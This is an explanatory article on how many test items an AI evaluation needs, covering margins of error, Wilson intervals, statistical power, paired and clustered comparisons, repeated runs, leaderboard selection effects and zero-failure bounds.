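# How many checkable test cases an AI evaluation needs before its results count as evidence

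## What a test score estimates and what makes an answer checkable

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. In the most common kind, an evaluator gives the system a fixed set of questions or tasks, marks each response right or wrong, and reports the share marked right as the score. A set that many evaluators use to compare systems is called a benchmark. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) compares benchmarks to standardized tests and measuring sticks, and credits them with large effects on the field. In 1987, a speech-recognition benchmark from the US defence research agency DARPA showed that the leading AI methods did no better than plain statistical ones, which helped cause a long slump in funding. A neural network's results on ImageNet, a test of image classification, helped end that slump in 2012.

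Whether a test score counts as evidence depends on how many cases it is based on and whether anyone could tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

### Items, runs, keys and graders

An item is one test case (a question, problem or task) with its own score. A run is one attempt at an item by a system. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an AI measurement network of nine countries and the European Union, uses "test item" for an item and "trial" for a run.

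The ground truth is the correct answer to an item. The answer key is the answer that the benchmark lists as correct, which can differ from the ground truth. For example, a key from 2020 gives Saturn 82 moons, but astronomers have since confirmed more than 200, so anyone who uses that key today will mark a correct answer wrong. A key error is an item whose listed answer is wrong or which has no single right answer. The grader is whatever decides if a response is correct: a program that looks for an exact match, a set of automatic tests, a person, or a second language model.

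### The items in hand and the cases they stand for

A 20-question chemistry test is meant to show how a system would do on chemistry questions of that sort, most of which nobody has written down. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes the test questions are a random sample from an unlimited, unseen "super-population" of questions. The score on the sample then estimates the score on the population, much as a poll of 1,000 voters estimates an election result. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software package for comparing evaluation scores, criticizes most published evaluations for presenting the score as an exact measurement, with no margin of error.

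This assumption matters a great deal. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) states, in the terms of educational testing, that a score is meaningful only to the extent that the items represent the domain. Items are also rarely drawn at random. Benchmark builders tend to use what is available or recent, and no formula for sampling error corrects for that.

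*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two quantities a test score can estimate. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the items in the benchmark, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider set of similar items. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy when the same data don't show which has higher generalized accuracy, because estimating generalized accuracy adds uncertainty from the choice of items.

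In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the margin of error depends on whether a score estimates performance on the tested problems or on new ones. They ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming-practice website. Averaged over the models, about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs, so the later runs mostly repeated the first. Counting one model's 495 runs as independent evidence gives a margin of error about half as wide as it should be for new problems. For the same 99 problems, the margin is about twice as wide as it should be, because differences in difficulty between problems add no uncertainty when the problems are fixed. The researchers add that they used the newest problems rather than a random sample, so even their figure for new problems is an idealisation.

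Some evaluations don't need to generalize beyond the items tested. A company that needs to sort 300 old contracts once cares only about those 300. If it checks the system's output on every one, there is no sampling error, and it can count the mistakes instead of estimating them. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, lists similar cases in research, such as comparing two models on one published set of problems or auditing a fixed bank of items. Repeating the exercise would use the same items, so the only remaining chance variation is between runs. In scientific work, the set may be a single item. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, observes that when the target is one valuable unsolved problem, performance on other problems doesn't matter.

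### Four kinds of claim

The simplest claim is about accuracy, for example that the system answers about 85% of such questions correctly. The number of items needed depends on the margin of error the reader will accept, and halving that margin takes four times as many items.

More often the claim is a comparison between systems. Miller remarks that a score usually has little meaning until it is compared with another model's score. Good systems often score only a few points apart, which can be less than the margin of error on either score, so comparing two systems tends to require more items than estimating one system's score. A paired comparison, which compares the systems item by item on the same items, reduces the number of extra items needed.

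Claims about safety and reliability are often claims that failures are rare. A system that fails once in 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of passing 100 cases without a failure. Passing all 100 is therefore very weak evidence that the failure rate is that low. The number of cases needed is inversely proportional to the tolerable failure rate.

One case can be enough to support a claim that something is possible. The Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing proposition in algebra, held that a certain class of polynomial maps can always be inverted by polynomials. In July 2026, work with the AI model Fable led to a three-dimensional map in that class that has no polynomial inverse. Tao (2026) writes the map out in three lines in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* and notes that a brief calculation verifies it. A second counterexample would have added nothing to the verdict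 on the conjecture, but it would add a lot to a claim about a level, such as how often AI systems find counterexamples like this.

Ye shows that a single success proves a model's chance of solving a problem is above zero, and that the chance may still be above zero after any number of failures. For example, a model that solves a problem in 1% of its runs has a more than one-in-three chance of failing 100 runs in a row.

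### Degrees of checkability

All of this assumes that someone can recognise a right answer. Checkability is how reliably someone can tell whether a response to an item is correct, and how much effort that takes. It comes in degrees, and reliability and effort do not always increase together.

Numerical answers are the easiest to check. A competition mathematics problem may take hours to solve, but a program with the answer key can check the result instantly by comparing two numbers. Wei points out that this is easy because somebody did the work in advance. Without a key, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. If the key contains errors, the program can grade answers incorrectly.

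No answer key can list every acceptable version of a program, so the usual grader runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. This is still fast, but the tests cover only some inputs, and a faulty program can pass them all. LeetCode's hidden tests are not exhaustive, and Zhou and colleagues say that wrongly accepted programs would add an error that their statistical model leaves out. They also say they had no stronger tests to bound that error. The site also enforces time and memory limits, and identical code can pass on one submission and fail on the next.

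A formal proof gives the most reliable verdict, but only on a narrow question. A mathematician or a model writes the statement and its proof in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Lean or Isabelle checks every step. *Construction-Verification* (2026) explains that in Lean, a statement is a type, a proof is a program of that type, and checking the proof means checking that the program has that type. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the three-dimensional map this way in Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

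The checker certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement matches the intended problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) warns that a benchmark can go wrong when a valid proof establishes something other than the intended problem. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), on the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, similarly separates three questions: whether the statement follows in the formal theory, whether the checking software is sound, and whether the statement is faithful to the intended claim. A human reader who knows the mathematics still has to judge the last of these.

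Many useful tasks have no mechanical check, so an expert has to read and judge the response. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing one. Wei gives a more extreme example: anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but testing it takes years. Experts can be strict or lenient, and they can disagree. The usual remedy is a rubric, a written scale that states what a response must contain to earn each mark. When a language model applies the rubric in the expert's place, NAAIMES advises evaluators to compare the model's marks with human judgements on a representative sample.

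Expert checking is expensive, which limits the number of items in a test. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), a paper on margins of error for small tests, cites a set of 510 contracts that law students labelled and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of $2 million. FrontierMath, which more than 60 mathematicians helped to build, has around 300 problems. A benchmark made from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, has 15.

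The least checkable questions are those with no agreed answer, such as whether a poem is beautiful. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) sets these aside as matters of social norm and individual feeling, with no objective standard for verification. People can still study them, for instance by asking how many readers prefer one poem to another, but that changes the item into a question about readers, which has an answer.

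Questions with no agreed answer make a test less informative when they are scored like ordinary items. Suppose 20 of a test's 100 items have no agreed answer, and the key's answer to each is effectively chosen at random from two options. A strong system and a weak one will both match the key on about ten of them. Those marks carry no information about ability, so the evidence comes from the other 80 items, but the evaluator still reports a test of 100 and uses 100 to calculate the margin of error. A system that correctly replies that a question has no settled answer gets no mark for it.

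Excluding everything that is hard to check can also change what an evaluation measures. NAAIMES warns that automating grading pushes evaluators towards abilities that machines can score easily, and away from the ability they set out to measure. According to Wei, virtually every popular benchmark of the past ten years has had objective answers that a grader can verify quickly. A score on such a benchmark is good evidence about tasks of that kind, but by itself it doesn't support conclusions about tasks whose answers nobody can mark quickly.

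### The margin around a score

Suppose now that the items are a random sample and the marking is perfect. The score can still miss the population value, because a different draw of items would have given a different score. The standard error is the typical size of that miss. If each item scores 1 or 0 and a share p of them score 1, the variance of a single item's score is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent items divides the variance by n, and the square root brings it back to the scale of the score:

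standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The textbook 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If evaluators repeatedly drew fresh sets of items and computed an interval from each set, 95% of those intervals should contain the true value. Bowyer and colleagues note that people often misread the 95% as the probability that the true value lies inside the particular interval they computed.

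If a system gets 17 of 20 items right, its score is 85% and the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 20), or about 8 points. The textbook 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 69% to 100.6%, although no score can exceed 100%. The 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem (the "CLT" in the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper), under which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. The average of 20 scores near the top of the scale does not follow one closely. On a 20-item test of tool use, Bowyer and colleagues found textbook intervals that passed the ends of the scale and others that had no width. An interval has no width whenever a system gets every item right, because the standard error is then zero, which would mean that 20 questions were enough to know the system's accuracy with certainty.

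An interval that Edwin Wilson published in 1927 avoids both faults. The textbook method computes the standard error from the observed score. Wilson's method asks instead which true values would put the observed score within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from each candidate true value in turn. The condition is a quadratic equation, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval. With z = 1.96:

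( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 17 correct answers out of 20, the Wilson interval is about 64% to 95%. Its middle is near 79%, below the observed 85%, because the formula moves the estimate towards one half, especially when the test has few cases. For 20 out of 20, the interval is 84% to 100%. On small tests, the Wilson interval also contains the true value at close to the stated rate, while the textbook interval contains it less often than stated.

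If a system answers 1,700 of 2,000 questions correctly, its score is again 85%, and the choice of formula hardly matters. The standard error is 0.8 points, and the interval is 85% plus or minus about 1.6 points. The textbook margin is ten times smaller than before because the test has a hundred times as many items. This result rules out failure rates of one in three and one in 20, both of which were compatible with the result of the smaller test.

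These margins cover chance error, which comes from having too few items. They do not cover systematic error from bad checking, which adding items of the same quality does not reduce. Suppose a system answers 85% of questions correctly, and the grader rejects one in every 20 correct responses but catches all the wrong ones. The expected score is then about 81%, whether the test has 20 items or 2,000. With 20 items, the interval is so wide that it will usually still include the true 85%. With 2,000, it will typically run from about 79% to 82.5%, which excludes the true value.

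## Statistical theory: how many items a score or a comparison needs

An evaluator who chooses an acceptable margin of error can calculate how many items to write. The statistical methods are old, and much of their current use in AI evaluation follows Miller, who brought them from other sciences. Miller recommends reporting a standard error with every score, comparing systems question by question, accounting for related groups of questions, averaging over repeated runs, and checking in advance that the test is large enough to detect the difference the evaluator hopes to find.

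### Items for a chosen margin

The 95% margin, m, is 1.96 standard errors, or 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n ). Solving for the number of items gives:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Nobody knows the score p before the test, so the cautious choice is to assume 50%, where p(1 − p) is largest. Any other score will give a smaller margin of error than planned.

| Margin (percentage points) | Items needed at 50% accuracy | Items needed at 80% accuracy |
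|---|---|---|
| ± 10 | 96 | 61 |
| ± 5 | 385 | 246 |
| ± 3 | 1,067 | 683 |
| ± 1 | 9,604 | 6,147 |

Leaderboards often print scores to a tenth of a point. A margin of error that small would require about 960,000 items at 50% accuracy, so the last digit is noise on almost any real benchmark. Bowyer and colleagues object to using formulas like the one behind this estimate for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, where the Wilson interval is safer.

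### Significance, power and the smallest detectable gap

Suppose one system's true accuracy is 80% and another's is 85%, and each is tested on its own random sample of n questions. The variances of the two scores add, so the standard error of the difference between them is √( (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / n ).

The p-value is the probability that two equally good systems would show a gap at least as large as the one observed. By convention, researchers call a gap statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, which happens when the gap is larger than 1.96 standard errors. About one in 20 comparisons between equally good systems will meet that threshold by chance.

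A test can also miss a real difference. Statistical power is the probability of a significant result when a difference of a given size exists. If the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap will fall short about half the time, so the power is only 50%. The usual target is 80%, which takes a true gap 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. That is the minimum detectable difference. For it to equal five points in the example, n must be:

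n = 2.80² × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.05² ≈ 900 items per system

With 200 items per system, the power is about 26%, so the test would fail to detect the better system's lead roughly three times in four. A gap has to reach about 7.4 points to be significant at this size, so any significant lead for the better system would overstate its true lead of five points.

A gap below the minimum detectable difference doesn't show that two systems are equal. This matters most when a developer hopes to find no difference. Quantization, for example, stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to make it cheaper to run, and the developer hopes it did no harm. A test that is too small will usually find no difference even if it did. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) argues that comparisons between quantized and full-precision models routinely lack statistical power, and proposes that researchers state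 the detectable difference before they run the test. Basile, Sarvazyan and González (2026), in *How Many Samples Do We Need?*, make the same criticism of many evaluations of language software and offer a free program, sk-power, for planning the size of a test.

### Scoring both systems on the same items

Most benchmarks give every system the same items, which makes a paired comparison possible. Items that both systems get right, or both get wrong, favour neither. The evidence is in the disagreements. Let d be the share of items on which the two systems disagree and δ the true gap in accuracy. On each item the difference between the systems is +1, 0 or −1, with variance d − δ², and the number of shared items needed is:

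n = ( 1.96 √d + 0.84 √(d − δ²) )² / δ²

The first square root leaves out δ because the significance threshold assumes equal systems, for which δ is zero.

Suppose the systems in the 80% against 85% example disagree on 15% of items: only the better system succeeds on 10% of all items, and only the worse one on 5%. The formula then gives about 470 shared items, compared with 900 per system when the two are tested on separate items.

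Pairing reduces the number of items needed by more when the two systems tend to solve the same ones. If their successes were unrelated, they would disagree on 29% of items, and the comparison would again need about 900. If the better system solved everything the worse one solved, they would disagree on only 5%, and about 155 items would be enough. Miller calls the improvement from pairing "free", since even unrelated models tend to do worse on the same questions.

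Real models come close to the middle case. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the variance of the paired difference is about p(1 − p), the variance of one model's score on one item. At that variance, two systems scoring 80% and 85% would disagree on about 15% of items. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reanalysed 40 comparisons among five small open models and found that pairing cut the number of items needed by a median factor of 2.15.

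The table below applies this to some well-known benchmarks. The figures for separate items come from Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design*. Those for shared items come from the paired formula and assume that the systems disagree on 25% of items, as Wang's rule implies for systems near 50% accuracy.

| Benchmark | Items | Detectable gap, separate items | Detectable gap, shared items |
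|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 33.4 points | 24.6 points |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 15.2 | 10.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | 13.9 | 9.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 500 | 8.8 | 6.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 5,000 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 14,042 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

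The smallest gap a benchmark can detect depends on which two systems are compared, because d varies from pair to pair. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about long videos, a 3.0-point gain from adding evidence to the model's input was more informative than a 3.5-point gain from selecting different video frames. Adding evidence changed the outcome on only 2.5% to 7.5% of questions, so the measured gain was less noisy.

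Even when systems agree on most items, a small test can fail to detect small gaps between their scores. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has 322 test items. On average, any two of its top five systems disagree on 3.6% of the items. At a strict significance level of 1%, the smallest detectable gap is 3.6 points, but the largest gap among the five is 2.8. Each language has about 26 items, and two systems that disagree on a quarter of those would need a gap of 34 points to be distinguished. *PolyRoute* therefore doesn't rank systems by language.

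Sourada, Vendrame and Hajič (2026), in *Music I Care About*, estimated detectable gaps between models by drawing samples of different sizes from a bank of questions about music. The detectable gap was 30 points with 15 questions, 6 with 300 and 2 with 1,500. These figures are too optimistic for an evaluation that uses one sample, because each significance test compared the models across ten samples of the stated size. For one sample of 300 questions, the paired formula gives a detectable gap of about 8 points if the models disagree on 25% of them.

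Software can also lead evaluators to use too few items. To tell 65% from 60% when the two systems' results have a correlation of 0.3, an evaluator needs 1,028 shared items. A natural shortcut is to take the figure for separate items from a standard calculator and multiply it by one minus the correlation. Kotawala found that this gave 515, about half the number needed, with three of the five formulas and tools compared.

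### McNemar's exact test

When two systems disagree on only a few items, the bell curve behind these formulas is a poor approximation. McNemar's exact test avoids this approximation. It drops every item on which the systems agree and treats each remaining item as a fair coin toss, equally likely to favour either system if they are equally good. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses the test to compare its Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B word by word.

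Suppose two systems take the same 30 items, and one gets 24 right and the other 21, a lead of ten percentage points. If they disagree on only five items, the split is 4 to 1. Five tosses of a fair coin give at least four heads with probability 6/32, and at least four tails with the same probability, so p = 12/32 = 0.375. Equally good systems would therefore produce a split at least this uneven more than a third of the time. Even a 5 to 0 split gives p = 0.0625, so a comparison needs at least six disagreements before any result can reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

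*SudoBench* (2026), which tests how AI agents handle authorization, reports the power of this test for its 45 scenarios. The smallest gap the test can detect with 80% power is about 18.5 points when two systems disagree on ten scenarios, and 42.4 points when they disagree on all 45.

Small tests can still detect large differences. Suppose one system solves none of ten tasks, and another solves eight of ten different tasks of the same kind. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for separate samples, takes as given that eight of the 20 attempts succeeded. If success did not depend on the system, the probability that all eight successes would belong to the second system is 45/125,970. Doubling this to allow for the opposite result gives p ≈ 0.0007. If both systems attempted the same ten tasks with the same scores, they would disagree on eight, all in the second system's favor, and McNemar's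 test would give p = 2/256, or about 0.008.

Either result is strong evidence that the second system is better at such tasks. The size of its advantage is uncertain, since the Wilson interval for 8 out of 10 is 49% to 94%.

### Items that come in groups

All these calculations treat the items as independent. A reading test might have ten questions on each passage, and a system that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several of them wrong together. The ten questions then carry less information than ten questions on ten passages. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If each cluster has k items, and results within a cluster have correlation ρ:

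design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × ρ

effective number of items = n / design effect

If a test has 500 questions, ten on each of 50 passages, and scores on questions about the same passage have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 500 questions then give about as much precision as 179 independent ones. The true margin of error is 1.67 times the one from the simple formula, which assumes independent questions.

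Writing more questions about the same passages helps only a little. With this correlation, 50 passages cannot give more precision than 250 independent questions, however many questions the evaluator adds. At ten questions per passage, the evaluator needs 140 passages to match the precision of 500 independent questions.

Evaluators don't have to guess the correlation. Miller's clustered standard error estimates its effect from the results. Each item's deviation is its score minus the average score. For every pair of different items in the same cluster, the method multiplies the two deviations, and it adds the sum of these products to the variance:

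clustered SE² = simple SE² + (1/n²) × (sum of the products, counting each pair in both orders)

If items in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller computed the simple and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the simple one, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. It was 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and 1.1 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test.

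When comparing two systems, the relevant correlation is between the differences in their scores on questions from the same cluster. Even a tiny correlation can have a large effect if the clusters are big. Kotawala examined the ten highest-ranked models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, or about 859 per subject. The models in fourth and fifth place were 6.6 points apart. If the questions were independent, 432 would be enough to detect that gap. But the gap came mostly from particular subjects. The correlation within subjects was only 0.036, yet accounting for it raised the number needed to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. This correction is needed for a claim about academic subjects in general, which treats these 14 as a sample, but not for a claim about these 14 alone.

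Miller combines pairing and clustering in an invented example comparing two models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH but trails by 3.1 on HumanEval and 2.7 on MGSM, so Dreadnought looks better by number of wins. But only Galleon's lead on MATH is statistically significant, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 3.8 points. The other two intervals include zero, running from Galleon being 7.2 points behind to 1.0 ahead on HumanEval, and from 6.1 behind to 0.7 ahead on MGSM, so both of Dreadnought's wins could be chance.

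### More items or more runs

An evaluator can also run each system several times on every item and average the results. Miller separates the variance of a score into two parts. One comes from the choice of items, since some are harder than others, and the other comes from chance differences between runs. With K runs on each of n items:

variance of the score = ( variance between items + variance between runs / K ) / n

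Adding items reduces both parts of a score's variance, the part between items and the part between runs, while adding runs per item reduces only the second. Miller gives an example in which the system's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 100% across items. The variance between items is then 1/12, and the average variance between runs is 1/6. Running each item twice instead of once removes a third of the total variance, and running it four times removes half. More runs can't remove more than two thirds, because the variance between items remains.

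With the same figures, an evaluator with a budget of 2,000 runs gets a standard error of 1.1 points by running 2,000 items once each, and 2.2 points by running 200 items ten times each. New items are therefore the better choice whenever they cost no more than another run, but they often cost far more because somebody has to write them and establish the answers.

For a comparison between two systems, A and B, the sample-size formula becomes:

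n = 2.80² × ( ω² + σ²A / KA + σ²B / KB ) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance, across items, of the difference between the two systems' chances of success. The σ² terms are each system's variance between runs, and KA and KB are the numbers of runs. Miller sets ω² to 1/9 and the variance between runs to zero, and finds that detecting a three-point gap takes 969 independent questions. This result is the basis for the advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. If each system instead has a variance between runs of 1/6 and answers each question only once, the same formula requires almost 3,900.

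The formula also shows that repeated runs have a limited benefit. Miller calculates that on a test of 198 questions, running each question ten times instead of once would lower the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to avoid run-to-run noise, as some evaluators do. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. At temperature zero it always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance between runs disappears, but the variance between items triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and averaging over repeated runs cannot reduce it. The change can also shift the average score. For some multiple-choice tests,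 a better method is to use the probability that the model assigns to the correct option as the score.

In Wang's measurements, repeated runs help comparisons more than they help single scores. The same items are hard for similar models, so pairing cancels much of the noise from the choice of items but leaves the noise between runs. On HumanEval, for two typical models at about 50% accuracy, a gap has to reach 11 points to be significant without pairing or averaging. Either method alone lowers that to 8 points, and both together lower it to between 2 and 4. On SWE-bench Verified, for versions of one model at different stages of training, the noise from the choice of items was only about a sixth of the noise between runs. Wang did not adjust for clusters, and doing so could raise the share of noise that comes from items.

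Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the noise between runs for AI agents, systems that use tools over many steps. They tested three models with two sets of supporting software at two temperatures, running each combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation, because small numerical differences in the computation still change some of the model's words. On one task, two runs were identical until the 94th token (a word or part of a word). One then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

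Bjarnason and colleagues calculate from the typical variation that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and a one-point improvement about 36. Those run counts are for detecting improvements on the same 500 tasks. If the difference between two agents varied from task to task as much as in Miller's example, even unlimited runs on 500 tasks could only detect gaps of about 4.2 points or more on new tasks. The limit would be much lower for two nearly identical agents.

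Repeated runs also measure consistency, which a single run can't. One agent in the study solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt on average. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, which is the relevant figure for someone who can check the results and try again. But it solved only 15.5% all five times, and that figure matters more to someone who has to rely on every attempt.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) is an extreme case, with 52 runs for each pairing of a coding agent with a model, all on the same task. These runs can show precisely how much results vary on that task, but they provide only one item of evidence about coding tasks in general.

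### The best of many systems

The discussion so far applies to one or two systems chosen in advance. Leaderboards draw attention to the top system, and when scores are noisy, luck has usually raised that system's score. Suppose 20 systems, each with a true accuracy of 80%, take independent tests of 200 items. The standard error is 2.8 points. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the winner will score about 85% on average. The textbook 95% interval around the winning score will exclude the true 80% more often than not.

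With 2,000 items, the winner would score about 81.7%. The inflation is also smaller when all 20 systems answer the same items, because an easy set raises every score. The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on new items, where its expected score is 80%.

The same thing happens when a developer tries 20 prompts or 20 versions of one model and publishes only the best result. Readers can't correct for attempts the developer doesn't report. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes this practice on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. The site let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only their preferred version's score. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points on the Arena's scale. Experiments on the real site confirmed that a provider can gain by making several submissions,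 even of the same model.

Making many comparisons also produces more false alarms. Among 20 systems there are 190 pairs, and if all 20 are equally good, about nine or ten pairs will look significantly different at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and is slightly less strict. Both reduce statistical power. With 190 comparisons, telling 80% from 85% takes about 1,200 shared items instead of 470. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares 37 models, which makes 666 pairs. Holm's correction raises its smallest detectable difference at 100 items from 0.28 standard deviations to 0.48, and offsetting that would take about three times as many items. These corrections guard against false claims that one system differs from another, but they don't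 correct the winner's inflated score.

Kotawala checked how many published rankings rest on enough items, requiring 80% power to detect a gap of the observed size, a stricter standard than statistical significance. Of the 40 comparisons among small open models, 11 had too few items, or 14 after a Bonferroni correction. Before the correction, the comparisons with too few items included every gap of two points or less and none above five points. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with 10,042 questions, one model's lead of 0.46 points had a p-value of 0.049 by the approximate version of McNemar's test and 0.054 by the exact version. A leaderboard that people can check at any time needs a stricter threshold, because they may stop and declare a winner when a lead is due to chance. On MMLU-Pro, a threshold that stays valid under continuous checking roughly doubled the number of items required.

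### Reusing the same test set

Developers who repeatedly adjust a system after seeing its score can fit it to the particular items in the test. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with an attack on a prediction contest with yes-or-no answers. A contestant submits many lists of random guesses, keeps those that score at least half, and takes the majority answer for each item. The kept lists match the hidden answers slightly better than chance by luck, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. The false advantage grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of items. In their experiment, 4,000 of 12,000 answers determined the public score. The final submission scored above chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

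Their remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats that previous best, so the attacker learns very little from most submissions. Blum and Hardt prove that the error on the leading score grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, even if contestants use everything they learn.

Ordinary contestants did much less damage than the attack. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions to a real contest on Kaggle, a competition site, and found little sign of fitting to the test. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own method. Sampling error was a larger problem than fitting to the test. In paired tests on 8,400 separate test items, only two of the nine submissions ranked just below the leader differed significantly from it after a Bonferroni correction.

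Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) ran a larger check on ImageNet, after almost ten years of intense use. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they built a new test set of 10,000 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, of which sampling error could explain about one. The better, later models tended to lose slightly less, and the ranking hardly changed. If developers had been fitting their models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most rounds of adjustment. Recht and colleagues concluded that reuse was an unlikely cause and that the new images were slightly harder.

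Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later traced most of the drop to how the new images were matched to the old ones. The matching relied on selection frequency, the share of human labellers who agree that an image shows the named object. Errors in measuring that share biased the selection of new images. After a correction, about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Using ten thousand images had reduced the sampling error to about one point, but a small flaw in how people chose them moved the scores by about eight points.

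## Statistical theory: how many cases a claim of robustness needs

Developers often claim that a system is robust, meaning that it keeps working when conditions vary. Their evidence is often a test in which the system never failed. Such a result only puts an upper limit on the plausible failure rate, and after a small test that limit is still high.

### Zero failures and the rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a share q of cases, and an evaluator draws n cases at random. The chance that the system passes all of them is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of q at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

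(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is very close to −q, so:

q ≈ 3 / n

If a system passes all n test cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. After 100 cases with no failures, the failure rate could still be about 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million uses. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no failures.

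The rule is familiar in medicine, where a small trial may end before anyone has suffered a rare complication. Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that seeing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts.

A system's true failure rate has to be well below the target for it to have a good chance of passing. At a true rate of 0.1%, it has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 cases without a failure. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%. An evaluator can plan to allow one failure, but the upper bound on the failure rate is then about 4.7/n, so the test needs about 4,700 cases instead of 3,000. The evaluator has to choose between these plans in advance, because extending the test after a failure gives an unsafe system a second chance to pass.

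*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies this reasoning to a program that translates written descriptions into a formal engineering language. All 604 test cases ended without conformance errors, which puts the failure rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. The paper limits this claim to cases like those tested. Each case pairs a description with one of four language models. If all four models received the same descriptions, the test covered only 151 descriptions, and the bound for new descriptions could be as high as 2%.

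Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how far a clean result should change anyone's mind by comparing how likely that result is for an acceptable system and for a riskier one. An upper bound doesn't measure this. Suppose the riskier system gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and the acceptable one to 0.5%. A clean result on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench is about 14 times as likely for the acceptable system. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely. At these lower rates, exactly one harmful answer would be 1.5 times as likely for the riskier system, which makes it stronger evidence than a clean result.

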